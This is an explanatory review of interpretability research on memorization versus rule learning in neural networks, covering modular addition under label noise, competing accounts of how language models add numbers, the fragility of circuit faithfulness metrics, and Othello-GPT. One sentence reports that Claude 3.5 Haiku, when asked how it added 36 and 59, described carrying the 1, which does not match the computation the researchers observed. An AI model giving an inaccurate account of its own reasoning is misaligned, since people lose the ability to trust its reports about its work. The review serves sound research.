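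In *To Grok or Not to Grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained a network to add modulo 97. The network had no attention, only one hidden layer of 500 neurons that each squared their input. They trained it on half of the 9,409 possible problems, with 35% of the training answers replaced by random ones. Without weight decay or similar regularization, the network learned nearly all of its training labels, including the wrong ones, and also solved nearly all unseen problems. About 35% of its answers on the training set must therefore have come from memory. The other 65% could have come from memory or from the rule.

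To separate the two, Doshi and colleagues sorted the neurons by how regular their weights were. The general algorithm for this task consists of waves, so a neuron that takes part in it should have weights that rise and fall at a single frequency. The *inverse participation ratio* (IPR) measures this:

IPR = sum over all waves of (share of the weights' strength in that wave)²

The IPR is 1 if a single wave accounts for all the weights, and 0.1 if ten waves contribute equally. Each neuron has three lists of weights, one for each of the two input numbers and one for the possible answers, and its score is the average IPR of the three lists. In the trained network, the neurons formed two groups, one with high scores and one with low scores.

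Doshi and colleagues then pruned the network, permanently removing neurons one after another. When they removed the least periodic neurons first, the network gradually stopped reproducing the wrong labels but stayed accurate on unseen problems and on correctly labeled training problems. When they removed the most periodic neurons first, it became less accurate on both but kept reproducing the wrong labels. The network had therefore been using the rule for at least some of the correctly labeled training problems, even though it had memorized more than 1,600 others.

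Weight decay changed the mix:

| Weight decay | Wrong labels reproduced | Unseen problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all | Nearly all |
| 5 | Some | Nearly all |
| 15 | Almost none | All |
| 20 | Almost none | Almost none, after solving them earlier in training |

At a weight decay of 15, accuracy on the training labels was only about 65%, because the network gave the true sums for the mislabeled problems. It had learned the wrong labels earlier in training and then lost them. This fits the efficiency theory of grokking, since memorizing each wrong label takes extra weight, while applying the rule doesn't. At 20, the decay shrank all the weights toward zero, and the network lost the rule too.

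On a mislabeled problem, the logits have two peaks, one at the wrong label and one at the true sum. Without weight decay, the peak at the wrong label is higher. With a weight decay of 5 the two are similar, and with 15 the peak at the true sum is higher. So even the network that reproduces nearly every wrong label still applies the rule to those problems.

Dropout and batch normalization also favored the rule. Dropout switches off random neurons during training. The rule needs at most 49 frequencies and the network has 500 neurons, so several neurons can share a frequency and losing one matters little. Memorized answers have less redundancy. Batch normalization, which rescales the neurons' outputs, left the non-periodic, memorizing neurons in place but reduced their influence. The proportion of memorized answers fell while the proportion of these neurons hardly changed, so counting neurons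 would miss the effect. In transformers and deeper networks, only weight decay made the network ignore the wrong labels completely.

### A rule hidden by 80% noise

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, raised the share of wrong labels to as much as 80%. They trained similar networks, with between 17 and 4,097 neurons, on half of all addition problems modulo 113. At 80%, only about 1,280 of the roughly 6,400 training labels were right. The rule could still be recovered in principle, because the true answer to a given sum was the most common label, at 20%, compared with about 0.7% for each of the 112 wrong answers.

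At this noise level, networks that had learned all the labels did badly on unseen problems. For each neuron, Liu and Lu then found the strongest wave in its output weights and kept only that wave in all three lists of weights. The filtered network solved nearly all unseen problems. A second network, made from the discarded waves, reproduced most of the wrong labels but solved few unseen problems.

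One might suspect the filter of creating the rule that it finds, because it relies on knowing that the algorithm consists of waves. But waves alone are not enough. Suppose a neuron's waves start at the angles φ₁ and φ₂ for the two inputs and φ₃ for the answers. Its effect on the logit of answer c then includes the term

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113 + φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃)

where k is the neuron's frequency. This term is largest at the right answer only if φ₁ + φ₂ = φ₃. The filter doesn't adjust the angles, so training must have brought them into line. Liu and Lu found that the equation held approximately, though less closely when there was more noise.

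After training, the researchers also changed the function that each neuron applies to its input, without altering any weights. Accuracy on unseen problems stayed the same or rose, and the network reproduced fewer wrong labels. The memorized answers thus depended more on the exact shape of that function than the rule did.

The filter had a weaker effect on a transformer. Keeping only the 20 strongest frequencies in its output layer raised accuracy on unseen problems from 76.8% to 87.8% and cut the share of wrong labels it reproduced from 100% to 36.8%. *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (Ketha and Ramaswamy, 2026) reports a related effect in image networks that had memorized shuffled labels. Simple classifiers applied to the inner layers often did better on new images than the networks themselves.

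A network can therefore score low on the test set even when it has learned the rule. But we can't use the filter to measure what share of the output comes from that rule. Because the neurons are nonlinear, the outputs of the filtered network and the leftover network don't add up to the original output.

Noisy labels can also show what a network cannot memorize. Liu and Lu built a network that, like the one from He and colleagues, processes a + b and b + a identically, so it could not store different wrong answers for the two. It failed to learn all the noisy labels until they gave both orders of each problem the same wrong answer.

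### Splitting the network without knowing the algorithm

For most tasks nobody knows which waves, or which other patterns, to keep. Liu and Lu therefore tried to divide the neurons using a score that makes no assumption about the algorithm:

strength = largest output weight × φ(largest weight for first input + largest weight for second input)

Here φ is the neuron's activation function, and the weights are absolute values. The strength is the most that the neuron could add to or subtract from any logit. For example, if the largest input weights are 2 and 3, the largest output weight is 0.5, and φ leaves positive numbers unchanged, the strength is 0.5 × (2 + 3) = 2.5.

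The algorithm ranks the neurons by strength. It tests the strongest neuron alone, then the strongest two, and so on, and keeps the group that solves the most problems in a separate, correctly labeled set. Next it starts from the weakest neuron and adds others until the group reproduces a chosen share of the wrong labels. Strong neurons tended to be periodic. Ranking by strength also worked for modular multiplication, where selecting neurons by IPR gave no noticeable improvement because the pattern is not periodic in the usual order of the numbers.

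In wide enough networks, the two groups had no neurons in common, but the group chosen for generalization improved accuracy on unseen problems much less than the frequency filter did. Filtering that group improved accuracy further, though not to the level of the filtered full network. The neurons that the algorithm left out must therefore have contained part of the rule. Two groups can have no neurons in common even if most of the neurons in both contribute to memorization and generalization.

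The procedure also needs a set of problems with correct labels and a list of the wrong training labels. An experimenter who adds the noise has both, but someone studying an ordinary trained model usually doesn't have the list.

### Whether the noise or the rule comes first

Liu and Lu report that when they used the whole training set for every update, accuracy on the wrong labels rose slightly earlier than accuracy on the right ones. Wrong and right labels push the weights in partly opposite directions, and in their analysis the smaller, noisy group can gain more per example. With small batches, each update involves different wrong labels, and the effect weakens or disappears.

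They also report this order on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, but accidental matches can explain that result. After one pass through data with 5% wrong labels, their network matched 10.87% of the wrong labels and only 2.86% of the right ones. If it was wrong about 97.14% of the images and had memorized nothing, one in nine of its errors should match the random wrong label, since there are nine wrong digits. It would then match 10.8% of the wrong labels. With 20% wrong labels, it matched 10.75%, and the expected figure is again 10.8%. In modular addition, accidental matches stay below 1%, so they can't explain the rapid rise there.

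Other networks learn the rule first. Baygorrea and Gomes trained a network on MNIST in small batches with 20% wrong labels. After five epochs it gave the true label for 96.3% of the mislabeled images. Memorization began several epochs later, and after 200 epochs the network gave the wrong label for 98% of them.

### Exceptions stored in rule-following neurons

In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) studied ordinary addition of numbers between 1000 and 4999. They trained a four-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 problems, 5% of which had an answer with every digit wrong. Most of their analysis concerns the first digit of the answer, because the network almost always completed the true sum when given the right first digit.

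This network learned to add before it memorized. By step 4,000 it gave the true answer to nearly all the mislabeled problems, although it had never seen those answers. After step 5,000 it began switching to the wrong labels. By the end it reproduced nearly all of them and still solved nearly all new problems.

On mislabeled problems, the network still computed much of the true answer before overriding it with the memorized one. Du and colleagues applied the network's final output step to its earlier layers, a technique called the *logit lens*. One layer before the end, the true first digit had the highest score about 50% of the time and the memorized digit about 10%. In the last layer, the memorized digit had the highest score almost every time.

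To find out how the network memorized wrong labels, Du and colleagues compared the final network with a saved copy from step 1,000, which still gave the true answers. In one example, 3536 + 4028 equals 7564 but is labeled 6108. The neuron that mattered most for this memorized answer follows a range rule. In the earlier copy, it is active when the sum is between 2000 and 4000 or between 7000 and 9000, and its activation for this problem is 2.07. In the final network, it still responds to much the same ranges, but its activation for this problem is only 0.18. This drop helps the network output 6108 instead of 7564. Du and colleagues call such cases *outlier heuristics*, in which a neuron keeps its general rule and stores an exception as a small departure from it.

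They tested this explanation with activation patching. As the final network processed a problem, they replaced the activations in an MLP layer with those the earlier copy produced for the same problem, without changing any weights. In the higher layers, this sharply reduced the network's tendency to reproduce wrong labels and had little effect on new problems. Accuracy on the validation problems, which were not in the training set, returned to 100%.

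The earlier copy could already add, so its activations unsurprisingly lead to right answers. They still do so inside the later network, which is more informative. Memorizing the exceptions changed when these neurons were active but largely preserved how their activity affected the output.

A second task showed that memorized answers can depend on the steps of the rule. Du and colleagues trained a transformer on questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", again with some wrong answers. When they removed information about the mentor from an inner layer, the memorized wrong answers became less likely, even though the network could have stored them without identifying the mentor. The true answers to unseen questions declined more in probability.

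### One neuron, two jobs

These results make it hard to say what percentage of a network's neurons are for memorization. The neuron in the 3536 + 4028 example applies a range rule to thousands of problems and also helps store a wrong answer to one, so it would be a mistake to count it as only a memorization neuron or only a rule neuron.

Something similar happens in the network that Doshi and colleagues pruned, although its two groups of neurons look more separate. Each periodic neuron adds two waves and squares the result:

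(cos x + cos y)² = cos²x + cos²y + cos(x + y) + cos(x − y)

Only the cos(x + y) term depends on the sum of the inputs. In a very wide network, the other terms cancel out across neurons. With 500 neurons the cancellation is incomplete. Doshi and colleagues found that without weight decay, the non-periodic neurons, which store the wrong labels, also cancel the remaining terms and so reduce the rule's errors. Pruning these neurons increases the loss on unseen problems but doesn't affect accuracy, because the right answer still has the highest logit.

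The choice of ablation also matters. Setting the range neuron to zero would lower its activation on 3536 + 4028 only from 0.18 to 0. That should barely change the memorized answer, so an experimenter would miss the neuron's role in it. Restoring the activation to 2.07 reveals that role, because the network stored the neuron's lack of activity on this problem.

Dividing each activation into a part from the rule and a part from memorization may work better than dividing the neurons. For this problem, the rule accounts for an activation of 2.07, and the memorized exception changes it by −1.89. But this calculation requires a checkpoint saved after the network learned the rule and before it memorized the exceptions, so it can't be done for a network that memorizes first.

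### How random noise differs from natural exceptions

Errors in real data are rarely random. In *NoiseBench*, Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik (2024) compared real and simulated labeling errors in a task where a language model marks the names of people, places and organizations in news text. The simulated errors confused the same categories about as often as the real ones, but fell on random words. At first the model fit the true labels better than the simulated errors, which it memorized later, but it began fitting the real errors immediately. Expert annotators' errors, at a rate of 5.5%, lowered its score on correctly labeled test text from 94.0 to 89.8 out of 100, while simulated errors at a similar rate lowered it only to 93.7. Real errors lowered the score more than simulated ones in five of the six comparisons.

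The likely reason is that real errors have patterns. For instance, annotators marked "Swiss" as a location, an understandable mistake that a model can learn to repeat on other sentences. *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise* (2024) found that in a set of images labeled by people, wrongly labeled deer were often labeled "horse". A network can learn such mistakes as a heuristic, so reproducing a wrong label no longer proves that the network memorized it.

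Natural exceptions, such as irregular verbs, can also be correct. A network can ignore a random label without losing accuracy on unseen problems, but if it ignores an irregular verb, it will get that verb wrong wherever it appears.

Still, random labels and natural exceptions seem to use some of the same parts of a network. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) trained image networks to concentrate memorization in chosen neurons. Switching these neurons off reduced accuracy on mislabeled images to 3%. The networks also began to misclassify a few correctly labeled training images, which were atypical or ambiguous.

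## Adding two numbers in language models

The networks in the last two sections each learned one narrow task, whereas language models learn arithmetic, along with their other abilities, while learning to predict text. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) describes two camps in earlier research on how these models add. One finds an algorithm like those in small networks, and the other finds a bag of heuristics. The main study on each side examined largely the same models.

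### Finding the circuit for 226 − 68

Nikankin and colleagues studied four models trained on text in the usual way, without extra arithmetic training: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B, and GPT-J. Their main results concern Llama3-8B, which treats each whole number up to about 1,000 as a single token. The prompt "226 − 68 =" is therefore four tokens long, and the model has to produce the whole answer, 158, in one step.

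To find the important components, they patched activations from another problem, such as 21 + 17, into the run on 226 − 68, one component at a time. They counted a component as important if the swap made the original answer, 158, less likely or the other problem's answer, 38, more likely. For each of the four basic operations, they used 100 problems that the model had answered correctly.

The circuit works in three stages. The first MLP layer adds information about each number. For example, one of its neurons responds to numbers above 100, and another to numbers ending in 8. A few attention heads then copy the two numbers and the operation sign to the position of the "=". From layer 16 on, the MLPs at that position turn this information into an answer.

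The circuit's faithfulness averaged 0.96 across the four operations. Six of Llama3-8B's 1,024 attention heads were enough for addition, subtraction and division, while multiplication needed 20 and reached a faithfulness of only 0.90. But this version of the circuit still includes every MLP layer, which together hold most of the model's parameters.

Nikankin and colleagues ranked the individual neurons in the later MLP layers. Faithfulness stayed high when they kept the 200 top-ranked neurons in each layer and fixed the others at their average values. That is about 1.5% of each layer, or 3,200 neurons across 16 layers. The arithmetic operations rely on partly different neurons, so each has its own list of 3,200.

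### Sorting neurons into rules

To find out what these neurons respond to, the researchers plotted each neuron's activation for all pairs of numbers from 0 to 300. Many of the plots showed clear patterns. One neuron in layer 24 is active in subtraction when the answer lies between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of the numbers in that range, including 158. Other neurons respond to only one of the two numbers, and often pass information to later layers instead of raising the logits of answers directly.

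The researchers used such plots to list the types of rules. A rule can concern a range, a remainder (such as "the first number is even"), a pattern of digits, or two equal numbers. For division, it can also concern a small set of answers.

A program then compared every neuron with every rule. For example, if 5,000 problems fit the rule that the answer is between 150 and 180, the program takes the 5,000 problems on which the neuron is most active and counts how many fit the rule. For neurons that promote answers directly, the program instead ranks the problems by how much the neuron raises the right answer's logit. An overlap of at least 60% counts as a match. Of the 3,200 neurons, 91% matched at least one rule.

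The 60% threshold is stricter for some rules than for others. Half of all problems have an even first number, so a neuron active at random would overlap with the rule "the first number is even" by about 50%. It would overlap with a rule about one particular last digit by only 10%, so an overlap of 60% is weak evidence for the first rule and strong evidence for the second. Nikankin and colleagues had no list of correct labels to check against, and chose 60% by estimating the wrong matches by hand.

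A neuron can also match several rules at once. One addition neuron in the last layer promotes the answers 250 to 259 more than any others. The program matched this neuron to answers between 240 and 270, answers between 250 and 300, and answers with 5 as the tens digit.

The 91% figure is a share of the neurons already selected as important, and each neuron counts once, regardless of the size of its effect. It therefore doesn't mean that heuristics produce 91% of the model's correct answers. The other 9%, about 290 neurons, could contribute a twentieth or a third of the correct answers' logits without changing the figure.

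### Switching the rules off

Two ablation experiments come closer to measuring behavior. In one, the researchers set to zero all the neurons that matched a given rule, and tested the model on 100 problems covered by the rule and 100 others. Accuracy on the covered problems fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, more than it fell on the others.

The model still solved most of the covered problems because some neurons stay inactive on problems that fit their rule, and because several rules support each answer. Since the rules overlap, we can't add up the drops for different rules.

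In the other experiment, they chose the neurons separately for each problem. They listed all the rules that fit the two numbers and the answer, then removed the neurons that matched those rules best. Accuracy fell much further than when they removed the same number of neurons whose rules didn't fit. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 neurons per layer, a few hundred in all, brought accuracy close to zero.

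This shows that the labels pick out neurons that the answer depends on, but not that those neurons work independently, as the phrase "bag of heuristics" suggests. The experimenters used the right answer to select the neurons, so many of the selected neurons promote it. Removing those would make the model answer incorrectly whether the neurons were separate rules or parts of one coordinated calculation.

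### Wrong answers and the history of training

If Llama3-8B uses a bag of heuristics, its failures seem to come from heuristics that add too little to the right answer's logit, rather than from missing heuristics. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that the model solved with 50 that it got wrong. On average, the wrong ones had more neurons whose heuristics matched the problem, but together these neurons added slightly less to the right answer's logit. The sample and the difference in logit contribution were both small.

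They also asked whether the rules had replaced an earlier mechanism, as the circular algorithm replaces memorized answers in grokking. They examined published copies of Pythia-6.9B saved during training, every 10,000 steps from step 23,000 to the end at step 143,000. The final set of rule neurons built up gradually. At each stage, neurons that already had their final rule supplied on average 79% of what all the rule neurons contributed. Removing the neurons that matched a problem ruined accuracy at every stage, so there was no sign of another mechanism.

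An earlier mechanism could still have appeared and disappeared before step 23,000, the first checkpoint that does arithmetic well enough to study. Even the fully trained Pythia-6.9B solves only 30% of the additions and 4% of the subtractions. It solves 75% of the divisions, but half of the division problems have the answer 0. Llama3-8B solves 97% of the additions, and its rules may have developed differently.

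### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached a different conclusion about GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, a close relative of Llama3-8B. They used sums of numbers from 0 to 99 and added instructions to the prompt, which helped the weaker models considerably. GPT-J solved 80.5% of these sums, compared with 23% in the other study, which used numbers up to 300 and gave no instructions. They analyzed GPT-J in the most detail.

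They began with how the model represents a single number. A Fourier transform of its activations after the first layer showed strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10. One direction also rose steadily with the size of the number. They added a wave with a period of 100, partly because our number system is decimal. Each number then has a place on four circles and a height along a line:

helix(a) = [a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

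For example, the number 27 is 7/10 of the way around the period-10 circle and halfway around the period-2 circle, as is every odd number. A point that moves along a line while circling it traces a helix. This helix has nine coordinates, one for the line and two for each circle.

To test whether the model uses this structure, they ran it on a sum with a different first number. They then replaced the activation for that number with a reconstruction of the original one, and measured how far the original answer's logit rose:

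| Replacement | Rise in the logit |
|---|---|
| Full original activation | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
| The four circles without the line | 6.83 |
| The nine directions in which activations vary most | 6.13 |
| A polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

The helix recovers 86% of the effect of the full activation, with nine numbers in place of thousands. A helix fitted to the numbers in a scrambled order had no such effect. The 86% measures how well the helix describes one of the inputs, and is little evidence of how the model adds. The helix fits some other tasks less well. When the model had to multiply by 1.5, the helix recovered 66% of the effect, while the nine directions of greatest variation recovered 85%, so the model must also use features of numbers that the helix leaves out.

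Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that language models add numbers with the Clock algorithm, which is known from modular addition. In GPT-J, attention heads copy the helices that represent the two numbers to the last position, mostly in layers 9 to 14. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and later layers convert that helix into logits. At some layers, the nine coordinates of the sum's helix described the activations at the last position better than the 27 directions of greatest variation.

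They also tested individual neurons by keeping 1% of GPT-J's neurons (4,587) and fixing the others at their averages. The model still completed 80% of the prompts. They then described the input to each of the kept neurons with a formula that combines waves and straight lines in a, b and a + b and has 27 adjustable numbers. Replacing the real inputs with the formulas kept roughly 75% of the performance, which would be about 60% of the prompts.

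Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate how layers 14 to 18 perform the central step, turning the helices of the two numbers into the helix of their sum. They suspect that the layers use the trigonometric formulas of the Clock, but the Pizza algorithm or a large set of narrow rules could produce the same helix from the same inputs. They also say that the Clock may be only one of several methods the models use. The sum's helix had less effect in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models.

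### Where the two accounts conflict

Many of the findings are compatible. Suppose that a neuron reads the period-10 circle and computes

cos(2π(s − 5)/10)

where s is the sum. This equals 1 when the sum ends in 5, and 0.81 when it ends in 4 or 6. If the neuron is active only above 0.9, it is active only for sums ending in 5. The method of Nikankin and colleagues would label it as a heuristic for that last digit, and the method of Kantamneni and Tegmark would fit it with a wave of period 10. Both descriptions would be correct.

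Nikankin and colleagues think that waves are only part of a more complex mechanism. Some of the neurons they studied support this. One matches the rule that the answer to a subtraction is a multiple of 8, and the ten answers it promotes most, which include 96 and 192, are all multiples of 16. 96 and 196 have the same place on all four circles, but only 96 is a multiple of 8, so this neuron must use something besides the circles.

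The accounts also differ on how the neurons work together. In a bag of heuristics, removing one rule doesn't change what the others mean. The neurons in a circular algorithm must have angles that fit together, and a single neuron may point to a wrong answer that the others correct. We need to look at how groups of neurons combine to decide between the two accounts.

### Adding months with the same neurons

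*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "What is six months after August?". It found that the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February. Although the model represents the months on a circle, it does not find the answer by moving six steps around that circle.

They showed this by swapping activations between prompts. Activations from "6+8=" made the model answer a question about months with "February", and activations from a question about August made it complete a sum with 14. The model often gets questions such as "What is twenty months after October?" wrong. In 63% of the swaps from month questions it had answered wrongly, the activations still contained the right sum (30 in this example), so the addition had worked but the conversion to a month had failed.

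Much of the addition takes place in layer 18, where Feucht and colleagues identified 28 important neurons out of about 14,300. Setting these 28 to zero cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while setting all the others in that layer to zero cut it only to 86%. The 28 neurons therefore account for most of the layer's contribution to addition, but both tests left the other layers intact, so they don't show that these neurons can add on their own.

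The 28 neurons form six groups, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron's output is like an arrow on its group's circle, with a length set by the neuron's activation. For 18 + 4, the arrows of the period-5 group add up to one that points to 2, the remainder when 22 is divided by 5, though no single neuron's arrow has to point there. A circular algorithm requires this coordination, which there would be no reason to expect from a set of independent rules.

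Individually, the same neurons look like heuristics. In questions about hours, one neuron combines a signal that the starting hour is a multiple of 5 with a signal that the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1. Another is active when an even and an odd number make an odd sum, and a third when two even numbers make an even sum. Removing the last two moved probability from the right answer to neighboring numbers, so they sharpen the result.

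These neurons also partly explain the central step, where the model combines the two numbers. Each neuron in a Llama model multiplies two values computed from its input. In questions about months, days and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons computed one value from each quantity, so multiplying the values is a simple way to combine the quantities. In ordinary sums, every neuron computed both values from a mix of both numbers, so how they combine the numbers is less clear. GPT-J's neurons don't have this multiplication, so GPT-J must combine the numbers differently.

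The mechanism works across topics but only over a limited range of numbers. When Feucht and colleagues copied activations from a month question into a sum, the model sometimes output 114 instead of 14. The copied activations seem to determine the last two digits but not the hundreds digit, perhaps because sums of months never reach 100. The drop from 95% to 86% also came mostly from sums of two large numbers, and the selection of neurons may have missed some with long periods.

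*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), a philosophy paper, argues that this shared circuit gives grounds to trust the model on sums it has not seen, as long as the model keeps using the circuit and the circuit controls the output. For many questions about months, the circuit does not control the output, and the model computes the right sum but names the wrong month. The circuit also has a limited range, so it may add small numbers reliably but fail to supply the hundreds digit of a larger sum.

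### The same sum in symbols, words and code

In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) asked whether a model relies on the same neurons when the format of a calculation changes. They gave three Llama models the same calculations as symbols, as word problems and as Python code. They ranked the neurons separately for each format and kept those that appeared in all three lists. The lists overlapped most when they contained only the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer.

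Llama-3-8B sometimes solves a calculation in one format and fails on it in another. Copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one corrected over 97% of the failed additions and subtractions and 80% to 85% of the failed multiplications. Copying the activations of the same number of random neurons corrected almost none.

This is good evidence that the three formats share a late stage of processing, but weaker evidence that they share a method of calculation. The successful run used the same two numbers, and the model had already computed the answer by the time the late neurons were active. Copying their activations may therefore transfer the answer to the failed run.

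Naganna and colleagues also matched the shared neurons to rules, using the same 60% threshold. For addition, subtraction and multiplication, 94% to 100% of them matched some rule in every format. But on average only 30.6% matched exactly the same types of rule in all three formats (53.9% for addition). Most of the rest kept some of their rule types and gained or lost others. A label like "answers between 150 and 180" therefore describes a neuron's behavior on one set of prompts, and the same neuron may need a different label on another set. So even if 91% of neurons match a rule, we can't assume that each has one fixed rule.

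### Digit by digit, or roughly and exactly

Another possibility is that the model treats the digits separately, as people do on paper. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, looked for neurons whose activity depends on the digits in one column. For example, if 157 + 431 and 237 + 361 produce similar activity in a neuron, it may be responding to the 7 + 1 they share. The researchers sorted these neurons into circuits for the units, tens and hundreds.

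They then copied one circuit's activations from one problem into another. Llama 3 8B answers 347 + 231 with 578 and 261 + 512 with 773. When they copied the units circuit's activations from the second problem into the first, the answer became 573, with only the last digit changed. For addition, copying a circuit's activations replaced only the corresponding digit in 51% of trials for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. The rates for the much larger Llama 3 70B were between 15% and 33.5%.

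Column addition also requires carrying, which none of these problems involved. If the digits are random, only about 30% of three-digit additions have no carry from the units or the tens, so most sums are harder than the ones in this test. Baeumel and colleagues also copied the units circuit from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 produces a carry, into 347 + 231. The answer tended to become 572 rather than 582, so the last digit moved across without the carry. Some other part of the model must handle carrying, but they did not find it. Their evidence therefore supports separate processing of the columns but does not explain how the model carries between them.

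Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the heuristics may be parts of the digit circuits rather than an alternative to them. For example, a rule for answers between 900 and 999 is also a rule for a hundreds digit of 9, and a rule for even answers depends only on the last digit. In a small sample of neurons, they usually found such rules in the circuit for the corresponding digit.

Researchers at Anthropic had found a similar but not identical split in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's language models. As Baeumel and colleagues describe it, one pathway estimates the size of the answer while another computes its last digit. For 36 + 59, the first pathway adds something near 36 to something near 60 and gets a sum near 92. The second adds the last digits, 6 and 9, and gets a last digit of 5. If "near 92" means between 88 and 97, the only number that fits both results is 95.

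The bag of heuristics in the first section of this report solved 38 + 57 this way. The method needs no separate carry because the rough estimate already includes it. The exact pathway works like a memorized table of single-digit sums, and the model reuses its entries widely. For example, the entry for 6 and 9 is also active when the model predicts the year of a journal volume or the end time of an astronomical observation. When the researchers asked the model how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the 1, which doesn't match the computation they had observed.

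The evidence favors something between the two views. The parts are narrow enough to count as heuristics. But there are relatively few of them, the model reuses them for many tasks, and at least in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B they combine in an organized way. None of these studies shows a general algorithm that works for every pair of numbers.

### Sums that fit in one token

Nearly all of this evidence comes from problems whose answers fit in a single token. Nikankin and colleagues used numbers up to 300 and only problems with single-token answers, and Kantamneni and Tegmark used numbers up to 99. Neither study tested longer numbers, where a set of rules and a general algorithm would give different results.

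Producing a whole answer at once is also a different task from writing it digit by digit. Google's Gemma 2 9B treats each digit as a separate token, so given 347 + 231, it first has to produce only the 5 of 578. Baeumel and colleagues found that at this step, most of its late neurons were sensitive to the hundreds digits. A smaller group in a few layers was sensitive to the tens digits, perhaps to check for a carry, and none was sensitive to the units digits.

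A model that looks only one column ahead cannot reliably produce the first digit of 445 + 555, because that digit depends on a carry from the units. Nikankin et al. and Kantamneni and Tegmark both expect that models that split numbers into digits will need different or additional methods.

### How the scores depend on the method

The studies also disagree about how many neurons addition takes, largely because they measured different things:

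| Study | Neurons | What happened to other neurons | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikankin and colleagues | 1.5% of each later layer | Fixed at averages | High faithfulness |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | 1% of the model | Fixed at averages | 80% of prompts completed |
| Feucht and colleagues | 0.2% of layer 18 | Set to zero in that layer only | Accuracy of 86%, down from 95% |
| Baeumel and colleagues | About 60% of each layer studied | Left alone | One digit changed in 33% to 68.5% of trials |

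The last figure is much larger because Baeumel and colleagues selected neurons whose activity varied with the digits, even if those neurons had little effect on the answer.

The faithfulness score of a single circuit can vary widely depending on how it is measured. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* shows this for the GPT-2 circuit that completes sentences with the right name, which had a published score of 87%. Ablating individual connections between components instead of whole components raised the score, in one version to well over 100%. Using activations from another prompt instead of averages lowered it, as did ablating at every word instead of only at chosen ones. Some combinations of these choices produced scores below zero.

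The score also depends on whether we combine the prompts before or after dividing the circuit's lead by the full model's. Suppose the right name leads by 10 on one prompt and 1 on another in the full model, and by 8 and 2 in the circuit. If we add up the leads before dividing, the circuit scores 10/11, or 91%. If we divide first, it scores 80% and 200%, for an average of 140%. Dividing first also gave substantially higher scores for the real circuit. Scores varied widely between prompts, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent.

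None of these methods is the single correct one, because the choice of ablation helps define the task. An average over many prompts preserves whatever they have in common. Nikankin and colleagues averaged over arithmetic problems of all four kinds, so the ablated parts could still signal that the next token should be a number. Their score of 0.96 therefore measures how well the circuit chooses the right number, and is little evidence of how the model recognizes that it should calculate. Setting the ablated parts to zero instead would have removed that signal and might have given a different circuit.

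Their score also depends on the ratio of the right answer's logit to the highest logit, a loose stand-in for accuracy. Suppose a circuit gives the right answer a logit of 19 and a wrong one 20, for a ratio of 0.95. If the ratio is 0.5 with everything ablated, the circuit's faithfulness is (0.95 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.90, even if it gets every problem wrong in this way. Adding 100 to all the logits wouldn't change any probabilities, but it would raise the ratio from 0.95 to 0.99. A faithfulness of 0.96 therefore doesn't mean that the circuit solves 96% of the problems.

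Naganna and colleagues use the same ratio but leave all attention heads and early layers working when they test a circuit. Their baseline ablates those parts too, so even a circuit with no late neurons could score above zero, and their scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones. Feucht and colleagues avoid the ratio's problems by counting right answers. But they measured their drop from 95% to 24% by setting neurons to zero, and fixing the neurons at their averages might have produced a smaller drop.

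## Othello: legal moves from many local rules

For the board game Othello, researchers can work out what share of the possible heuristics they have found. They can't do this for arithmetic, because nobody has a complete list of the heuristics that a language model could use. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change color.

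Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer with eight layers and 25 million parameters on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network, Othello-GPT, learned to predict the next move from lists of squares alone, with no information about the board, the discs or the rules. In new games, its top choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time. When Li and colleagues retrained it without any games that open on square C5, which make up a quarter of all possible games, the figure was 0.02%. The network therefore can't have memorized whole games, but rules based on only a few squares would also work on new games.

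Li and colleagues then trained *probes*, small classifiers that read the state of each square from the network's activations. The best probe misread about 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for probes of an untrained network. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that a simpler probe, which only computes weighted sums of activations, is over 99% accurate if it labels discs as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move. When Li and colleagues changed the activations so that a probe read a different color on one square, the network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

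Many researchers took this as evidence that the network had learned a model of the game, and not just which moves tend to follow which. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, reported similar board representations in seven other language models trained on Othello. But Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) explain in *MetaOthello* that "world model" now usually means only an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the state of the world, however the network computes it.

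### A rule about four squares

In 2024, researchers investigated how Othello-GPT computes the board state and then the legal moves. Their best guess was that it uses a bag of heuristics for both steps, although they could not rule out that the network also contains a compact algorithm.

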